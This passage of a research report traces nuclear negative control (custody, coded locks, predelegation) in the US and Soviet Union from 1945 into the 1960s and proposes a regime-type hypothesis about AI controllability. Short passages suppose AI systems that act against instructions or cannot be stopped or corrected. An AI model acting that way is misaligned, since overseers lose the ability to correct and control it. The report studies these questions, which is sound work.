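# Negative control of nuclear weapons in autocracies and democracies, and what it predicts about AI control

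## What negative control is and why it conflicts with readiness

A government with nuclear weapons wants them ready for war, but it also wants to be certain that no officer, thief or ally can set one off without its permission. The measures it takes to ensure this are called negative control. Historians and strategists often say that Soviet and Chinese rulers cared more about negative control than American presidents did, because those rulers had more reason to fear their own armed forces. Some people now extend the claim to artificial intelligence (AI), expecting that rulers who controlled nuclear weapons so tightly will also insist on AI systems that stay under human command.

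Positive control, the counterpart of negative control, consists of the measures that ensure that the armed forces carry out a legitimate order to use nuclear weapons. These include radios that still work after an attack, airborne command posts, and crews trained to launch within minutes. American officials also use the term more loosely. *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear weapons, includes the guarding of warheads in "positive control". This report uses the narrower sense found in the Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, a study of American testing rules, where the term means the assurance that crews can always use the weapons.

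Both definitions depend on what counts as a "legitimate" order. In the United States only the president may order nuclear use, and in an autocracy the legitimate order comes from the ruler. Negative control therefore protects a country from unauthorized use by its officers, but not from use ordered by its president or ruler.

### The always/never dilemma

The conflict between the two kinds of control is usually called the always/never dilemma, a term from the political scientist Peter Feaver. In *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, his testimony to a Senate committee, Feaver (2017) explained the dilemma by starting with deterrence. A threat to retaliate deters an attack only if the enemy believes the weapons will work even after a surprise attack. An enemy who thinks a first strike could disable them has a strong reason to strike early in a crisis. So the weapons must always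 work when the president orders their use. But they must never go off by accident or on anyone else's decision, because a single detonation could set off an escalation that ends in general nuclear war. Measures that serve one of these demands can undermine the other.

Suppose an officer at a distant base can arm a bomb only after he receives a code from the capital. If he joins a plot, or decides during a retreat to fire before the enemy overruns him, he cannot use the bomb. But if an enemy missile destroys the capital, along with the leaders and the codes, a loyal officer cannot use it either, even though his country is at war and the dead leaders would have ordered retaliation. Feaver says such a system would "fail impotent", which is worse than failing safe. Strategists call an attack that kills a country's leaders, or cuts them off before they can order retaliation, a decapitation. The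 lock can also make such an attack more attractive, because the more a country's retaliation depends on one city, the more an attacker gains by hitting that city first. A device that makes peacetime safer can therefore make a crisis more dangerous.

The obvious fix is to give the officer the code in advance. He can then retaliate after the capital is destroyed, but the lock no longer stops him from launching without authorization. Feaver and Geers identify a further problem in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, a chapter comparing nuclear and cyber weapons. A commander with advance authority needs everything that goes into a valid launch order, so he can make an illegitimate order look valid to everyone below him.

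A government can ease the dilemma by spending money on duplicate command posts and hardened communications, so that the code still arrives after an attack. The American network for this purpose has more than 250 components, according to Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*. Feaver and Geers doubt that any sum would be enough, because a network able to survive every worst case would be prohibitively expensive, even if engineers could build it. Short warning times make the problem harder. Cortino and Murphy note that from 1957 the Soviet Union had a missile that could reach the continental United States in less than thirty minutes, which left less than that to detect the attack, wake the president, make a decision and get it to the crews.

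Nobody has fully resolved the conflict between negative control and readiness. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan wrote that political leaders had asked the American commands to do "the impossible" (quoted in Milan, *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*). He blamed the accidents and near misses he had studied on the limits of organisations in general, and he thought the commands had done better than anyone should have expected. If he is right, both autocracies and democracies will have lapses on record, so a lapse by itself is poor evidence about a regime.

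Feaver and Geers add that American leaders wanted civilians to hold far more control over nuclear weapons than over conventional ones, and that some measures securing civilian control made the always/never dilemma harder. An autocrat wants to ensure that the weapons cannot be used against him. The argument about regime type depends on how much weight he gives this demand.

### The tools and the threats they meet

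Custody means physically holding and guarding warheads, as distinct from having the authority to order their use. A government can give custody to one organisation and the missiles or aircraft to another. Officers who want to seize power or start a war on their own must then get the warheads from guards who answer to somebody else. Of all the tools of negative control, this one bears most directly on a coup. Democracies can use it too. In India, civilian agencies hold the warhead components and the armed forces hold only the delivery vehicles (Arceneaux 2015, *Rethinking Command & Control Systems in Emerging Nuclear Nations*).

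Warhead separation, or de-mating, means storing warheads apart from the missiles or aircraft that would carry them. A single service can do this while keeping custody of both. Separation protects against rogue crews and accidents with loaded missiles, and a thief who steals a missile doesn't get its warhead. But it slows a launch, because the weapons must first be assembled. Arceneaux (2023) warns in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability* that an adversary who sees warheads being moved for assembly may take this for preparation to attack.

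The two-person rule is meant to guard against a lone insider. In the Department of Defense's version, at least two certified people must be present whenever anyone has authorized access to a weapon, and each must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. The rule does not protect against two insiders working together.

Vetting personnel fills part of that gap by guarding against unstable officers and thieves who already have a pass. American candidates for nuclear duty go through a security investigation, a medical evaluation, a check of their personnel files and qualifications, and an interview. Their superiors keep evaluating them afterwards.

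A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from being armed until the right code is entered. It guards against use by a rogue officer, a thief or an ally hosting the weapon, because having the weapon is not enough to use it. The United States began fitting PALs to its weapons only in the 1960s. Narang (2019), in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3*, points out that a PAL only delays unauthorized use, since someone with enough time and skill could get around it. Its protection also depends on the rules about who holds the codes.

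Codes can't prevent a fire or lightning strike from detonating a weapon, so accidents require different engineering. American designers isolate the parts that trigger a detonation behind barriers that open only to a unique signal, and they add components that fail early in a crash or fire and leave the weapon inoperable. The Department of Defense requires that, before the weapon receives its enabling and arming signals, the chance of a premature nuclear detonation not exceed one in a billion over its lifetime in normal conditions. For each credible accident, the limit is one in a million.

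Predelegation works in the opposite direction from all of these. It gives commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons in defined emergencies, as a safeguard against decapitation. Its advantages, according to Feaver and Geers, are that it costs almost nothing, that a president can draw the conditions as narrowly as he likes, and that he can take back command once communications return. They find the case strongest for air-defence weapons, which are useful for only a few minutes and would explode mainly over American and Canadian territory. But predelegation weakens negative control. It works only if the commander can open any coded lock on the weapons, so preventing unauthorized use then depends on his integrity.

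A list of such devices can mislead, because people work around them. In his testimony, Feaver ranked the human element above procedures and procedures above hardware, and described a "paradox of control". The more tightly senior commanders restrict their subordinates, even to the point of preventing them from doing their jobs, the more reason the subordinates have to find shortcuts that their superiors do not know about or do not understand. A country with stricter rules on paper may therefore have looser control in practice.

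### Assertive and delegative control

The tools combine into two broad types of system. Under assertive control, political leaders keep the ability to use the weapons to themselves until late in a crisis. Under delegative control, military commanders have that ability early, even in peacetime. Ability is separate from authority here, so a submarine crew that can fire without a message from shore has the ability whether or not anyone has given it permission.

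Narang, who had himself sorted countries into these two types, came to think that the main difference between countries is when they delegate. Every state delegates at some point, because someone in uniform must fire the weapon. Arceneaux's 2023 paper accordingly adds a third type between the other two, conditional control, in which the government holds the weapons tightly in peacetime and hands over the ability to use them early in a crisis. A country that keeps its warheads in a guarded depot in peacetime may disperse them to field commanders in the first days of a war, so it would be a mistake to compare one country's peacetime practices with another's wartime practices.

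Delegation is also a poor measure of carelessness. Narang distinguishes two sorts of state that might delegate in peacetime. Some trust their personnel and procedures so well that they see little danger in it, including, in his view, the United States during the Cold War. Others have such weak communications that they expect to lose contact with their forces as soon as fighting starts, and they accept the danger because they see no alternative. He doubts that any state is in this position today, though Pakistan may have been for a short time after its 1998 tests. Arceneaux argues that assertive control typically results from political leaders' distrust of the military, so tight control doesn't always reflect well on a state either.

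Feaver had tried to explain such differences in *Command and control in emerging nuclear nations* (*International Security*, winter 1992–93). Reliable facts about new nuclear states were scarce, so he reasoned from general principles and left the testing to others. His first predictor was time pressure. A state that fears a sudden attack on its weapons or leaders has reason to give commanders, early on, the ability to fire, which pushes it towards delegative control. His second predictor was the relation between civilian leaders and the military. He proposed that a system becomes more delegative as this relation becomes more stable, and more assertive as it becomes more volatile.

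He called relations stable where the military is strong and largely runs its own affairs but keeps out of politics, and volatile where there is a history of coups or where leaders have used extraordinary measures of control that politicize the armed forces. A country already has a distribution of power when it acquires nuclear weapons, and a leader who worries about his generals will not hand them the most powerful weapon in the country. The two predictors can conflict, as they would for a ruler who has both a hostile neighbour minutes away and an army he does not trust. The second predictor is disputed, since Arceneaux's 2015 comparison of India and Pakistan found the opposite relationship.

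### From civil-military relations to regime type

An autocracy is a regime whose rulers cannot be removed in free elections, and a democracy is one whose rulers can. In a personalist autocracy, a single ruler dominates. Feaver's model does not include elections, so it does not directly support the popular claim that autocrats hold nuclear weapons more tightly. That claim also assumes that autocrats, because they cannot be voted out, are more likely to lose power by force and therefore watch their armed forces more closely. This is plausible as a tendency, but there are exceptions on both sides. The ruling party in an autocracy may control its army so firmly that it fears no coup, and an elected government may fear one.

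Negative control is only a partial guide to AI controllability, which is the degree to which the people responsible for an AI system can direct, limit, correct and stop it. Nuclear weapons and AI systems are both open to unauthorized use, meaning use by someone, or in some way, that the legitimate authority did not approve. But a warhead does not act on its own, so negative control deals only with people and accidents, whereas an AI system that carries out tasks by itself may do something that no person chose. A ruler's fear of his generals would not obviously lead him to worry about that. The two subjects have met directly once, in November 2024, when President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed on the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, as Cortino and Murphy record. Since a democracy and an autocracy endorsed the same sentence, the agreement does not show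 which of them cares more about human control.

The testable hypothesis is that, among countries that face similar military threats with similar means, autocracies give up more readiness than democracies do to prevent unauthorized nuclear use, and will also give up more speed and capability to keep AI systems controllable. The hypothesis compares what governments give up because a rich state can buy both good locks and good communications and sacrifice very little. Threats and means have to be similar because otherwise Feaver's time pressure, or poverty, could produce the same pattern even if regime type had no effect.

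Several observations would count in its favour:

- Autocracies divide custody or keep warheads apart from missiles for longer than democracies under a comparable threat.
- Controls tighten after a coup attempt or a purge, while the enemy's weapons stay the same.
- A country that changes its regime changes its nuclear controls soon afterwards.
- Autocratic governments hold back useful AI systems because nobody can reliably stop or correct them, and do so earlier than democracies, at a visible cost to themselves.

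Others would count against it:

- Autocracies predelegate authority to use nuclear weapons, or automate retaliation, when they fear decapitation.
- Controls follow warning time, money or the size of the arsenal, whoever governs.
- Democracies tighten their controls because legislators or the public force them to. Feaver credits members of Congress with pressing for PALs, and an autocracy has no such outside pressure.
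- Autocratic governments race to deploy AI systems that their own experts say they cannot control.

Rules about what an AI system may say on political subjects don't belong on either list, because a government can censor a chatbot thoroughly and still be unable to stop a more capable system that acts against instructions.

The United States has declassified many of its old nuclear instructions, but much of what outsiders believe about other countries' arrangements is inferred. Narang admits that he and others often inferred a state's command system from its broader nuclear strategy. If an analyst classifies a secretive state's control as tight because its strategy seems to require tight control, that classification isn't evidence that secretive states control their weapons tightly.

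## 1945–1962: American soldiers gain custody of the bomb while the Soviet secret police guard theirs

At first, both the United States and the Soviet Union kept atomic bombs away from the officers who would have to use them. Congress gave the American bombs to a civilian commission, and Stalin put the Soviet programme under his secret police chief. By 1962, American officers held most of their country's warheads, and several senior commanders had written permission to use them if they could not reach the president. As far as outsiders can tell, field commanders inside the Soviet Union still held no warheads in peacetime. The Soviet account is much less certain than the American one, because it is based on one agent's report, a handful of telegrams and histories that appeared decades later, while the American account is based on minutes, directives and stockpile counts.

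### Civilian custody and its critics

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put a five-member civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), in charge of developing, making and holding atomic weapons. Congress had soundly rejected a proposal to let serving officers sit on its board and run its staff. According to the Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), supporters of the Act expected scientists to cooperate more readily with civilians, and thought that people directly responsible to the president should control such a destructive force. Byron Miller wrote in an early account of the law that a few supporters also doubted whether armed forces trained in an authoritarian way would respond to the public will. The president could still hand weapons to the military whenever he chose.

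*The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972* (Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, 1975), a study for the Pentagon, explains that a joint military organisation had charge of the weapons' security while the AEC held custody. The services wanted custody as well. In late 1947 General Brereton, chairman of the committee that linked the services to the AEC, told the AEC's chairman, David Lilienthal, that the forces could not be ready unless they held the completed weapons themselves. At a meeting the following May, Norris Bradbury, director of the Los Alamos laboratory, argued that the weapons were too complex for military custody. They needed constant inspection by people who could recognise a fault and design an improvement, and he thought the military could not learn to do this. General Nichols presented the services' case the next day, arguing that men could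 rely on the bomb in battle only if they had already handled, assembled and repaired it. The officers had to concede part of Bradbury's point because they did not yet have enough trained men.

The Soviet blockade of West Berlin brought the argument to President Truman in July 1948. James Forrestal, the Secretary of Defense, warned that splitting responsibility between two organisations would cause confusion if an enemy attacked. He said the military did not want to take the decision to use the bomb away from the president. Lilienthal replied that the bomb was a unique instrument with wide political consequences, and that the law on custody had been written with the president's prerogatives in mind.

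Truman sided with Lilienthal. He had told Forrestal a few days earlier that he did not want "some dashing lieutenant-colonel" deciding when to drop an atomic bomb. In a passage of Lilienthal's diary excerpted in *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War* (Burr 2020), Truman says that the bomb "isn't a military weapon" because it wipes out women, children and unarmed people. Forrestal recorded that Truman also privately admitted the coming election had influenced him, and said they could look at the question again afterwards. The budget director, James Webb, who had seen Truman reprimand the service chiefs in writing that spring, told Lilienthal that giving atomic bombs to such "competing, jealous, insubordinate" services was a terrible prospect. This was distrust of officers, but nobody involved was worried about a coup.

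Civilian custody also did little to delay an attack at the time, because getting the bombs from the AEC would add little to the time the bombers already needed. General Kenney, who commanded the Strategic Air Command, the Air Force's bomber arm, estimated in 1948 that it would take up to five days for a single bomber to take off with an atomic weapon, and up to thirty for a full bomber group to attack.

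### How the armed forces got the bombs

The early bombs allowed a compromise because their nuclear component was a separate capsule that crews had to insert before use. The government could give the military the rest of the bomb and keep the capsule. On 14 June 1950 the AEC handed the military 90 bombs without capsules for training. The Korean War began eleven days later, and by the end of July Truman had allowed 89 sets of non-nuclear parts to go to American bases in Britain. The capsules stayed in the United States, and the plan was to fly them out in an emergency. In 1952 Truman sent non-nuclear parts to bases in French Morocco as well, without informing the French.

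Truman released the first complete bombs, nine of them, on 6 April 1951. He assigned them to General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, who held them as the president's personal representative. By then the AEC's own chairman thought AEC custody had become meaningless, because the military was already doing most of the inspection and maintenance. That spring the Joint Chiefs of Staff turned down an offer of capsules to match the parts they already had, calling the move untimely without explaining why. In September 1952 Truman accepted that the military should hold all weapons stored abroad, and as many at home as readiness required.

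President Eisenhower carried this out. In June 1953 he sent capsules to Guam and to aircraft carriers, and in 1954 he approved complete weapons for Britain and Morocco. Meanwhile the Department of Defense had argued, in terms Truman would have rejected, that atomic weapons were "not basically different from other weapons" because they too were one element of a larger system. In a 1953 statement, *Transfer of Custody of Atomic Weapons*, the department asked for custody of every completed bomb. The AEC thought it could get a transfer order from the president to a storage plant in twelve minutes. Roger Kyes, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, objected that this assumed ideal conditions, and that in an emergency people would have to reach many others at scattered sites. Forrestal had made much the same arguments five years before, but the delay mattered more now that the Soviet Union had atomic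 bombs and aircraft to deliver them.

Wainstein and colleagues' figures show how fast the balance changed. Each row gives the stockpile at the end of the fiscal year, in June, and the two columns add up to the uncensored yearly totals in the Department of Defense's history.

| Year | Weapons held by the AEC | Weapons held by the armed forces | Armed forces' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1949 | 169 | 0 | 0% |
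| 1951 | 429 | 9 | 2% |
| 1953 | 1,152 | 9 | 1% |
| 1954 | 1,463 | 167 | 10% |
| 1955 | 1,499 | 781 | 34% |
| 1956 | 2,262 | 1,358 | 38% |
| 1957 | 3,578 | 2,250 | 39% |
| 1958 | 3,385 | 4,017 | 54% |
| 1959 | 3,968 | 8,337 | 68% |

The AEC column overstates what civilians controlled in the later years. Under an agreement of May 1956, several senior commanders could declare a defence emergency, after which the AEC's custodians would release their remaining weapons without a specific order from the president. The AEC also withdrew its civilians from the ships and aircraft that carried weapons, leaving military officers to exercise custody on its behalf. In February 1957 Eisenhower extended this arrangement to high-yield weapons at every dispersed site. These officers may have followed the commission's rules carefully, but they were not much of an obstacle to their own services.

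The capsule compromise was failing as well, because thermonuclear bombs and other newer weapons had built-in nuclear components that could not be held back separately. In February 1959 Eisenhower gave the military custody of the dispersed high-yield weapons, which left the AEC with only the reserve in depots at home. One control tightened in March 1960, when a commander's declaration stopped releasing the reserve automatically and the transfer began to require an order from the Joint Chiefs or a higher authority. President Johnson ended the AEC's remaining custody in February 1967. By then warheads sat on missiles in silos and submarines, and officials had accepted that AEC custodians would badly degrade the deterrent now that the time for decisions had shrunk from hours to minutes.

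### Eisenhower gives authority in advance

Custody gave officers the ability to use the weapons, and Eisenhower also authorized some of them to do so. He began in the mid-1950s with air defence over American territory, and on 22 May 1957 he signed a broader authorization covering other emergencies. His officials took until the end of 1959 to turn it into instructions, with revisions into May 1960.

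Burr (2001), in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*, published the instructions for the National Security Archive, a private research centre in Washington. They allowed commanders, including the heads of the Strategic Air Command, the European Command and the Atlantic Command, to use nuclear weapons if there was no time for a presidential decision and the enemy had launched one of several kinds of attack. These included missiles fired at the United States from a submarine, a nuclear attack on the country by other means, and a major assault on large American forces abroad. The authority lapsed as soon as the commanders could reach the president or his successor.

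Commanders could respond with nuclear weapons to a non-nuclear assault on American forces abroad. If Soviet tanks had overrun the American army in West Germany, for example, the commander in Europe could have used nuclear weapons first. Eisenhower had reservations about this, but he tolerated the risk because he believed that Soviet leaders would not choose their own destruction.

He worked hard to limit it. He rewrote passages so that nobody could assume the authority "through accident or misinformation". At a meeting in June 1958 he said that delegating to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out". Notes of the discussion, obtained by the National Security Archive, show that he did not want an officer at the level of the Seventh Army's commander to receive the power without specific presidential approval. Only six or seven commanders were to read the instructions, and each had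 to certify that he had shown them to nobody else. John Foster Dulles, the Secretary of State, expected a leak anyway, and feared that allies would then restrict American weapons on their soil or try to expel American forces.

Written limits depended on the commanders who received them. According to Feaver and Geers, General Curtis LeMay, then head of the Strategic Air Command, told a presidential commission in 1957 that he would destroy Soviet bombers on the ground if he saw them massing for an attack. The declassified parts of the instructions do not permit a strike before the enemy attacks. LeMay had left the command before the instructions took effect, but his remark shows how a commander could read a general promise of trust as wider permission.

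The arrangement outlasted Eisenhower. On 19 January 1961 he and his aide showed President-elect Kennedy the book of advance authorizations. Documents described in the Los Angeles Times article *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* suggest that both Kennedy and Johnson kept them. By 1968, according to Feaver and Geers, a plan called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president was dead or missing. Johnson's advisers recommended planning separate responses for the two countries and answering a conventional attack without nuclear weapons.

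This policy followed from the fear of decapitation, which is part of the time pressure in Feaver's model. Elections did not produce it and could not have corrected it, since the public knew nothing of it until the 1980s.

### Who held the Soviet warheads

Stalin put his secret police chief, Lavrentiy Beria, in charge of building the Soviet bomb. After Stalin died in 1953, Beria's rivals executed Beria and purged many of his officers. This reduced the presence of state security in the nuclear complex, according to *Cold War Atomic Intel*, a CIA history. In June 1953 the programme became an ordinary-looking ministry, the Ministry of Medium Machine Building, but it remained secret and kept tight limits on access to nuclear sites and staff. Secret police control of the whole programme therefore ended, or at least weakened, in 1953, before the Soviet Union had a large arsenal to guard.

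The Defence Ministry had its own nuclear organisation, later known as the 12th Main Directorate. Eurasia Daily Monitor's *General Declares Russian Nukes Secure* (2007) dates its foundation to 6 September 1947, when Stalin created it to supervise tests. The Federation of American Scientists' profile *12th Main Directorate* describes the 1947 body as a small department that studied American weapons. According to the profile, the department merged with the civilian atomic administration after the first Soviet test in 1949 and took over the testing, storage and operation of warheads. That is hard to reconcile with a reorganisation of the whole programme in 1953, unless the earlier merger involved only the people who dealt with finished weapons.

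The best evidence on the KGB, as the secret police became in 1954, is the CIA's *Soviet Nuclear Weapons*, which reports what one source had learned up to mid-1961. According to the source, the KGB was in charge of guarding the depots and escorted warheads by rail directly to the units that were to receive them. The army's Chief Artillery Directorate stored and maintained the warheads. A depot could issue a warhead only on the authority of the Communist Party's Central Committee, which went to the defence minister and from him to the missile commander. Warheads and missiles were kept apart, and troops brought them together at a forward assembly point only after the decision to use them. The source ruled out a front commander, who would lead several armies in war, keeping his own stocks.

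The CIA marked the report as unevaluated. The source knew a lot about attaching warheads and training artillery officers, so he was probably close to the missile troops. He was less sure about the people who ran the depots, and could only guess at the job of one general he named. He did not mention the 12th Main Directorate. It may not yet have run the depots, or he may never have heard of it. Saichuk, in *Soviet nuclear support troops*, a history based partly on Soviet military documents, found that secrecy left even senior commanders with only a rough idea of how the storage units worked.

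Evidence from the following years points to the Defence Ministry. According to a Russian account of the Cuban operation published by the National Security Archive, troops of the 12th Main Directorate assembled, maintained and transported the warheads in 1962. In a 1964 report that Saichuk quotes, the chief of staff of the Kyiv military district wrote that his headquarters did not correspond with the directorate's units in his district and lacked accurate data on their real names and locations.

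The CIA's source said that in 1961 the KGB guarded the depots, the artillery was responsible for storage, and the Party had the power to release the bombs. The claim that the KGB "held" the Soviet bombs therefore goes further than he did. His account of the KGB guards is plausible, but he is the only source for it, and none of these accounts gives a date when the guards left. KGB men may have guarded the perimeter for years while Defence Ministry technicians worked inside. The evidence that warheads were kept separate from ordinary field commanders is stronger, because he and the Soviet documents agree on it.

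This separation also made Soviet forces less ready to use their warheads. In peacetime a depot could issue warheads only on a written order from the Chief of the General Staff. When General Kulikov, then the Chief, visited a missile division in 1975 and orally requested four warheads, the head of the depot refused, and Kulikov admitted that the refusal was right. A year later an army commander in Belarus ordered six warheads out of a depot as a readiness test, and put his signals chief beside the console to stop anyone reporting to Moscow. After fourteen hours no vehicle had left the park, mostly because of flat tyres. Bulgarian crews had practised for years with helicopters that could not lift a Soviet warhead, since nobody had told them what one weighed. These cases are later than the period in which American custody changed hands, but they are among the few concrete measures of how much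 readiness Moscow gave up.

### Soviet warheads in Cuba

In 1962 Nikita Khrushchev sent nuclear weapons to Cuba, where Soviet troops would have only a tenuous link to Moscow. The island held 158 warheads by the time of the American naval blockade, according to the FAS's *Cuban Missile Crisis*. Nearly 100 of them were for short-range missiles and cruise missiles that could have hit an invading force. A unit of the 12th Main Directorate under Colonel Beloborodov looked after the warheads. General Issa Pliev, an old friend of Khrushchev and of the defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, commanded the Soviet forces.

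The National Security Archive cautiously concludes that Pliev's men could not fire the R-12 and R-14 missiles, which could reach the United States, without codes from Moscow. Commanders of the short-range weapons needed no codes, but whether they had permission to fire is disputed. General Anatoly Gribkov, who had helped to plan the operation, said at a conference in Havana in 1992 that Moscow had authorized the use of these weapons against an American landing. The order he produced was a draft that Malinovsky had never signed. The draft shows that Soviet planners considered authorizing commanders in advance, as Eisenhower had done, and Pliev may still have had spoken permission.

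Any such permission had ended by the height of the crisis. At 16:30 on 27 October, Malinovsky (1962), in *Telegram from TROSTNIK (Soviet Defense Minister Rodion Malinovsky) to PAVLOV*, told Pliev that "you are prohibited from using nuclear weapons" from missiles, cruise missiles, short-range Luna rockets or aircraft without orders from Moscow. He "categorically" confirmed this, which suggests an earlier ban, and perhaps that somebody in Moscow was unsure whether Pliev had understood it.

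This telegram was the main safeguard on the short-range weapons. FAS thinks that an American invasion would most likely have triggered their use, which implies that the ban would have failed once the troops came under attack. Nobody can test that prediction. For its fewer than 100 short-range weapons in Cuba, Moscow depended on a commander's obedience, much as Washington depended on its own generals. Custody and command were also less separate in Cuba than in the Soviet Union. When Malinovsky ordered the R-12 warheads back to the Soviet Union on 30 October, he sent the order to Pliev.

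Moscow was equally cautious towards its ally. It originally planned to give the Cubans the short-range launchers and missiles and train them, while Soviet troops kept the warheads (Norris 2012, *Cuban Missile Crisis Nuclear Order of Battle*). The United States had similar arrangements with its allies in Europe, where it was about to add coded locks to the weapons. On 20 November Malinovsky told Pliev to leave the missiles in Cuba with conventional warheads and to ship home six nuclear bombs, 12 Luna warheads and 80 cruise-missile warheads.

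The submarine B-59 is the most famous case of Soviet control under strain, and one of the least documented. On 27 October American warships were dropping practice charges to force it to the surface, apparently without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Vadim Orlov, an officer on board, recalled decades later that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, ordered his crew to ready the torpedo but gave up the idea after talking with Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade. Other veterans have disputed parts of this account. Malinovsky's telegram of that day did not mention torpedoes, and a submerged submarine could not easily receive orders. If Orlov remembered correctly, the decision was up to the officers on board, because guards from a separate organisation could not keep the crew from a torpedo already in the boat.

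### Distrust, small numbers or slow missiles

The usual explanation for the Soviet Union's tight control of its warheads is that leaders distrusted their officers, and the arrangements of 1961 fit it well. Police guards, army technicians and Party officials each controlled one step, so officers planning a coup would have needed help from all of them to get a warhead. The division also protected the leaders against the police, whom they had good reason to fear after Beria. But the documents contain no Soviet equivalent of Lilienthal's diary, which records a leader's reasons for the system he wanted. The KGB would also have been an obvious choice of guard for a state that mainly feared foreign spies. The secrecy that *Cold War Atomic Intel* describes was meant to stop them, and it can explain much of the separation even if the leaders did not fear a coup.

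Stockpile size explains less. A government with a few dozen bombs can lock them all up, as the United States did until 1950, and American custody passed to the military while the stockpile grew more than tenfold between 1953 and 1959. If size were decisive, Soviet control should also have loosened as the arsenal grew. The Soviet missile army based mainly in Ukraine and Belarus went from about 200 warheads in 1962 to 1,875 in 1985, according to Saichuk. Yet the warhead depots still answered to their own directorate, and in 1975 opening them still required a written order.

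Slow delivery is a stronger rival explanation. American civilians kept custody of the bombs while bombers needed days to get ready. They lost custody as the Strategic Air Command put more aircraft on 15-minute alert, and gave up the last weapons when missiles in silos could launch within minutes. Soviet crews in 1961 had to fuel their missiles before launch, so storing warheads elsewhere delayed them less than it would have delayed the Americans. Speed can explain why a state was able to keep warheads apart from missiles, but not who guarded them, since the Soviet army could have kept both. The Soviet Union was also in greater danger of a disarming strike, with some 3,500 American weapons ready for use at the peak of the crisis. By Feaver's account, that time pressure should have pushed Moscow to delegate early, but it apparently did not do so for weapons on Soviet soil.

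Slow delivery is therefore probably the best explanation for why both countries could accept tight control at first. In 1948, when the United States had 56 bombs and slow bombers, an elected president did not let his own officers hold any of the bombs. Distrust better explains why Moscow kept a separate chain of command after its arsenal had grown, although it may have been distrust of spies as much as of generals. It is impossible to tell from this period how much regime type contributed, because the autocracy also had the slower missiles.

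## 1960–1997: Coded locks come late to American weapons

By 1960 the United States had largely stopped storing warheads away from the troops who would fire them, a safeguard the Soviet Union still relied on. American warheads sat next to missiles and aircraft, many of them on allied bases. To prevent unauthorized use there, American officials turned to coded locks called permissive action links (PALs). Coded controls took more than thirty years to reach every American force, and for part of that time the crews they were meant to stop already had the code.

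### Congress inspects the bases in Europe

The pressure for locks came from Congress, whose Joint Committee on Atomic Energy oversaw the nuclear programme. The law required the Department of Defense to keep the committee informed of its nuclear activities. Ramey, who directed the committee's staff, complained in *The JCAE and The Civilian Control of Atomic Energy* in 1960 that the department was failing to do so. His main example was custody. In 1958 the department had assured Congress that Americans would keep custody of the warheads, separate from the allied aircraft and missiles that would carry them. It then mounted American warheads on allied Thor and Jupiter missiles under a "two-key" arrangement, in which an American and an allied officer each held a launch key. Ramey thought this was joint custody at most. The committee learned of the arrangement officially only by asking, although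 newspapers and magazines were already printing photographs of an American major with his key.

Later in 1960 five members of the committee toured more than fifteen nuclear sites in eight countries, from Britain to Turkey. In February 1961, less than a month after Kennedy took office, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1961) sent him a summary of their report. In the covering letter, Representative Chet Holifield called the custody system "fictional" and warned of the consequences of an accidental or unauthorized detonation. He singled out the Jupiter bases in Italy and Turkey.

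Kennedy wondered whether control over these weapons "actually conformed to law". According to the National Security Archive, he and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped sending warheads to allied forces until plans for the locks were under way. In October 1961 a task force under General Partridge judged the safeguards on weapons under American control adequate, but wanted more done to prevent the seizure of weapons assigned to allies. It noted that commanders in Europe had orders not to fire, or even make final preparations to fire, without specific authority from the American commander-in-chief there. According to the archive's notes, reprinted by OpEdNews as *The U.S. Nuclear Presence in Western Europe, 1954-1962, Part II*, Secretary of State Dean Rusk was dissatisfied with the task force's report and told Kennedy that it had not concentrated on the security of the weapons.

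### Sandia's lock and the Joint Chiefs' objection

Harold Agnew, a physicist at Los Alamos, thought a coded switch inside each weapon could solve most of the custody problem. Sandia, the laboratory that engineered the non-nuclear parts of American weapons, was already working on such devices, and Agnew took an early version to a closed hearing of the committee. Two custodians unlocked the switch by connecting a decoder to the weapon by cable and dialling in a four-digit number, of which each man knew only two digits. Small gears and cams then took 30 to 150 seconds to release the switch.

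The armed services, including the heads of the Strategic Air Command and of NATO's forces in Europe, opposed coded locks almost unanimously. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who were responsible for the "always" half of the always/never dilemma, argued that "no single device can be expected to increase both safety and readiness", and considered the weapons in Europe safe enough for their purpose. Their successors held the same position, and in 1978 the Department of Defense history of custody still described the need for quick reaction as not "by any means compatible" with the requirements of safety. The services also disliked the device's original name, "prescribed" or "proscribed" action link (accounts differ). The later name, "permissive" action link, sounded less like a restriction on officers.

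In 1962 General Maxwell Taylor, Kennedy's military adviser, visited the laboratories and found two groups working on different problems. His memorandum, *Work Being Done on the Permissive Link* (1962), describes Sandia's lock as a simple device that could be ready for the Jupiters that autumn and would fit many other existing weapons. It did not protect against tampering or sabotage. The delay that Narang described would be two to four hours for an intruder who knew how to take the warhead apart. Livermore's more ambitious design was meant to protect against an ally seizing a weapon, a psychotic trying to fire one, a saboteur tampering with one or a thief taking a complete one. But it needed several more years of work and a special communications network, and Livermore could build it only into new weapons.

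Taylor was struck that nobody in government had told the scientists what the lock was for. The scientists had started the work on their own initiative and set their own criteria. They didn't know how much time they had, which weapons they were supposed to protect, or who in the chain of command would hold the code.

### Kennedy's order of June 1962

Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, tried to supply some of the missing guidance. His memorandum of 29 May 1962 is attached to the order that Kennedy issued a week later, the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), also known as National Security Action Memorandum 160 or NSAM 160. Wiesner identified four possible purposes of a lock, in rising order of difficulty:

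- It could stop a single psychotic individual.
- It could satisfy the legal and political requirement that the United States control its weapons.
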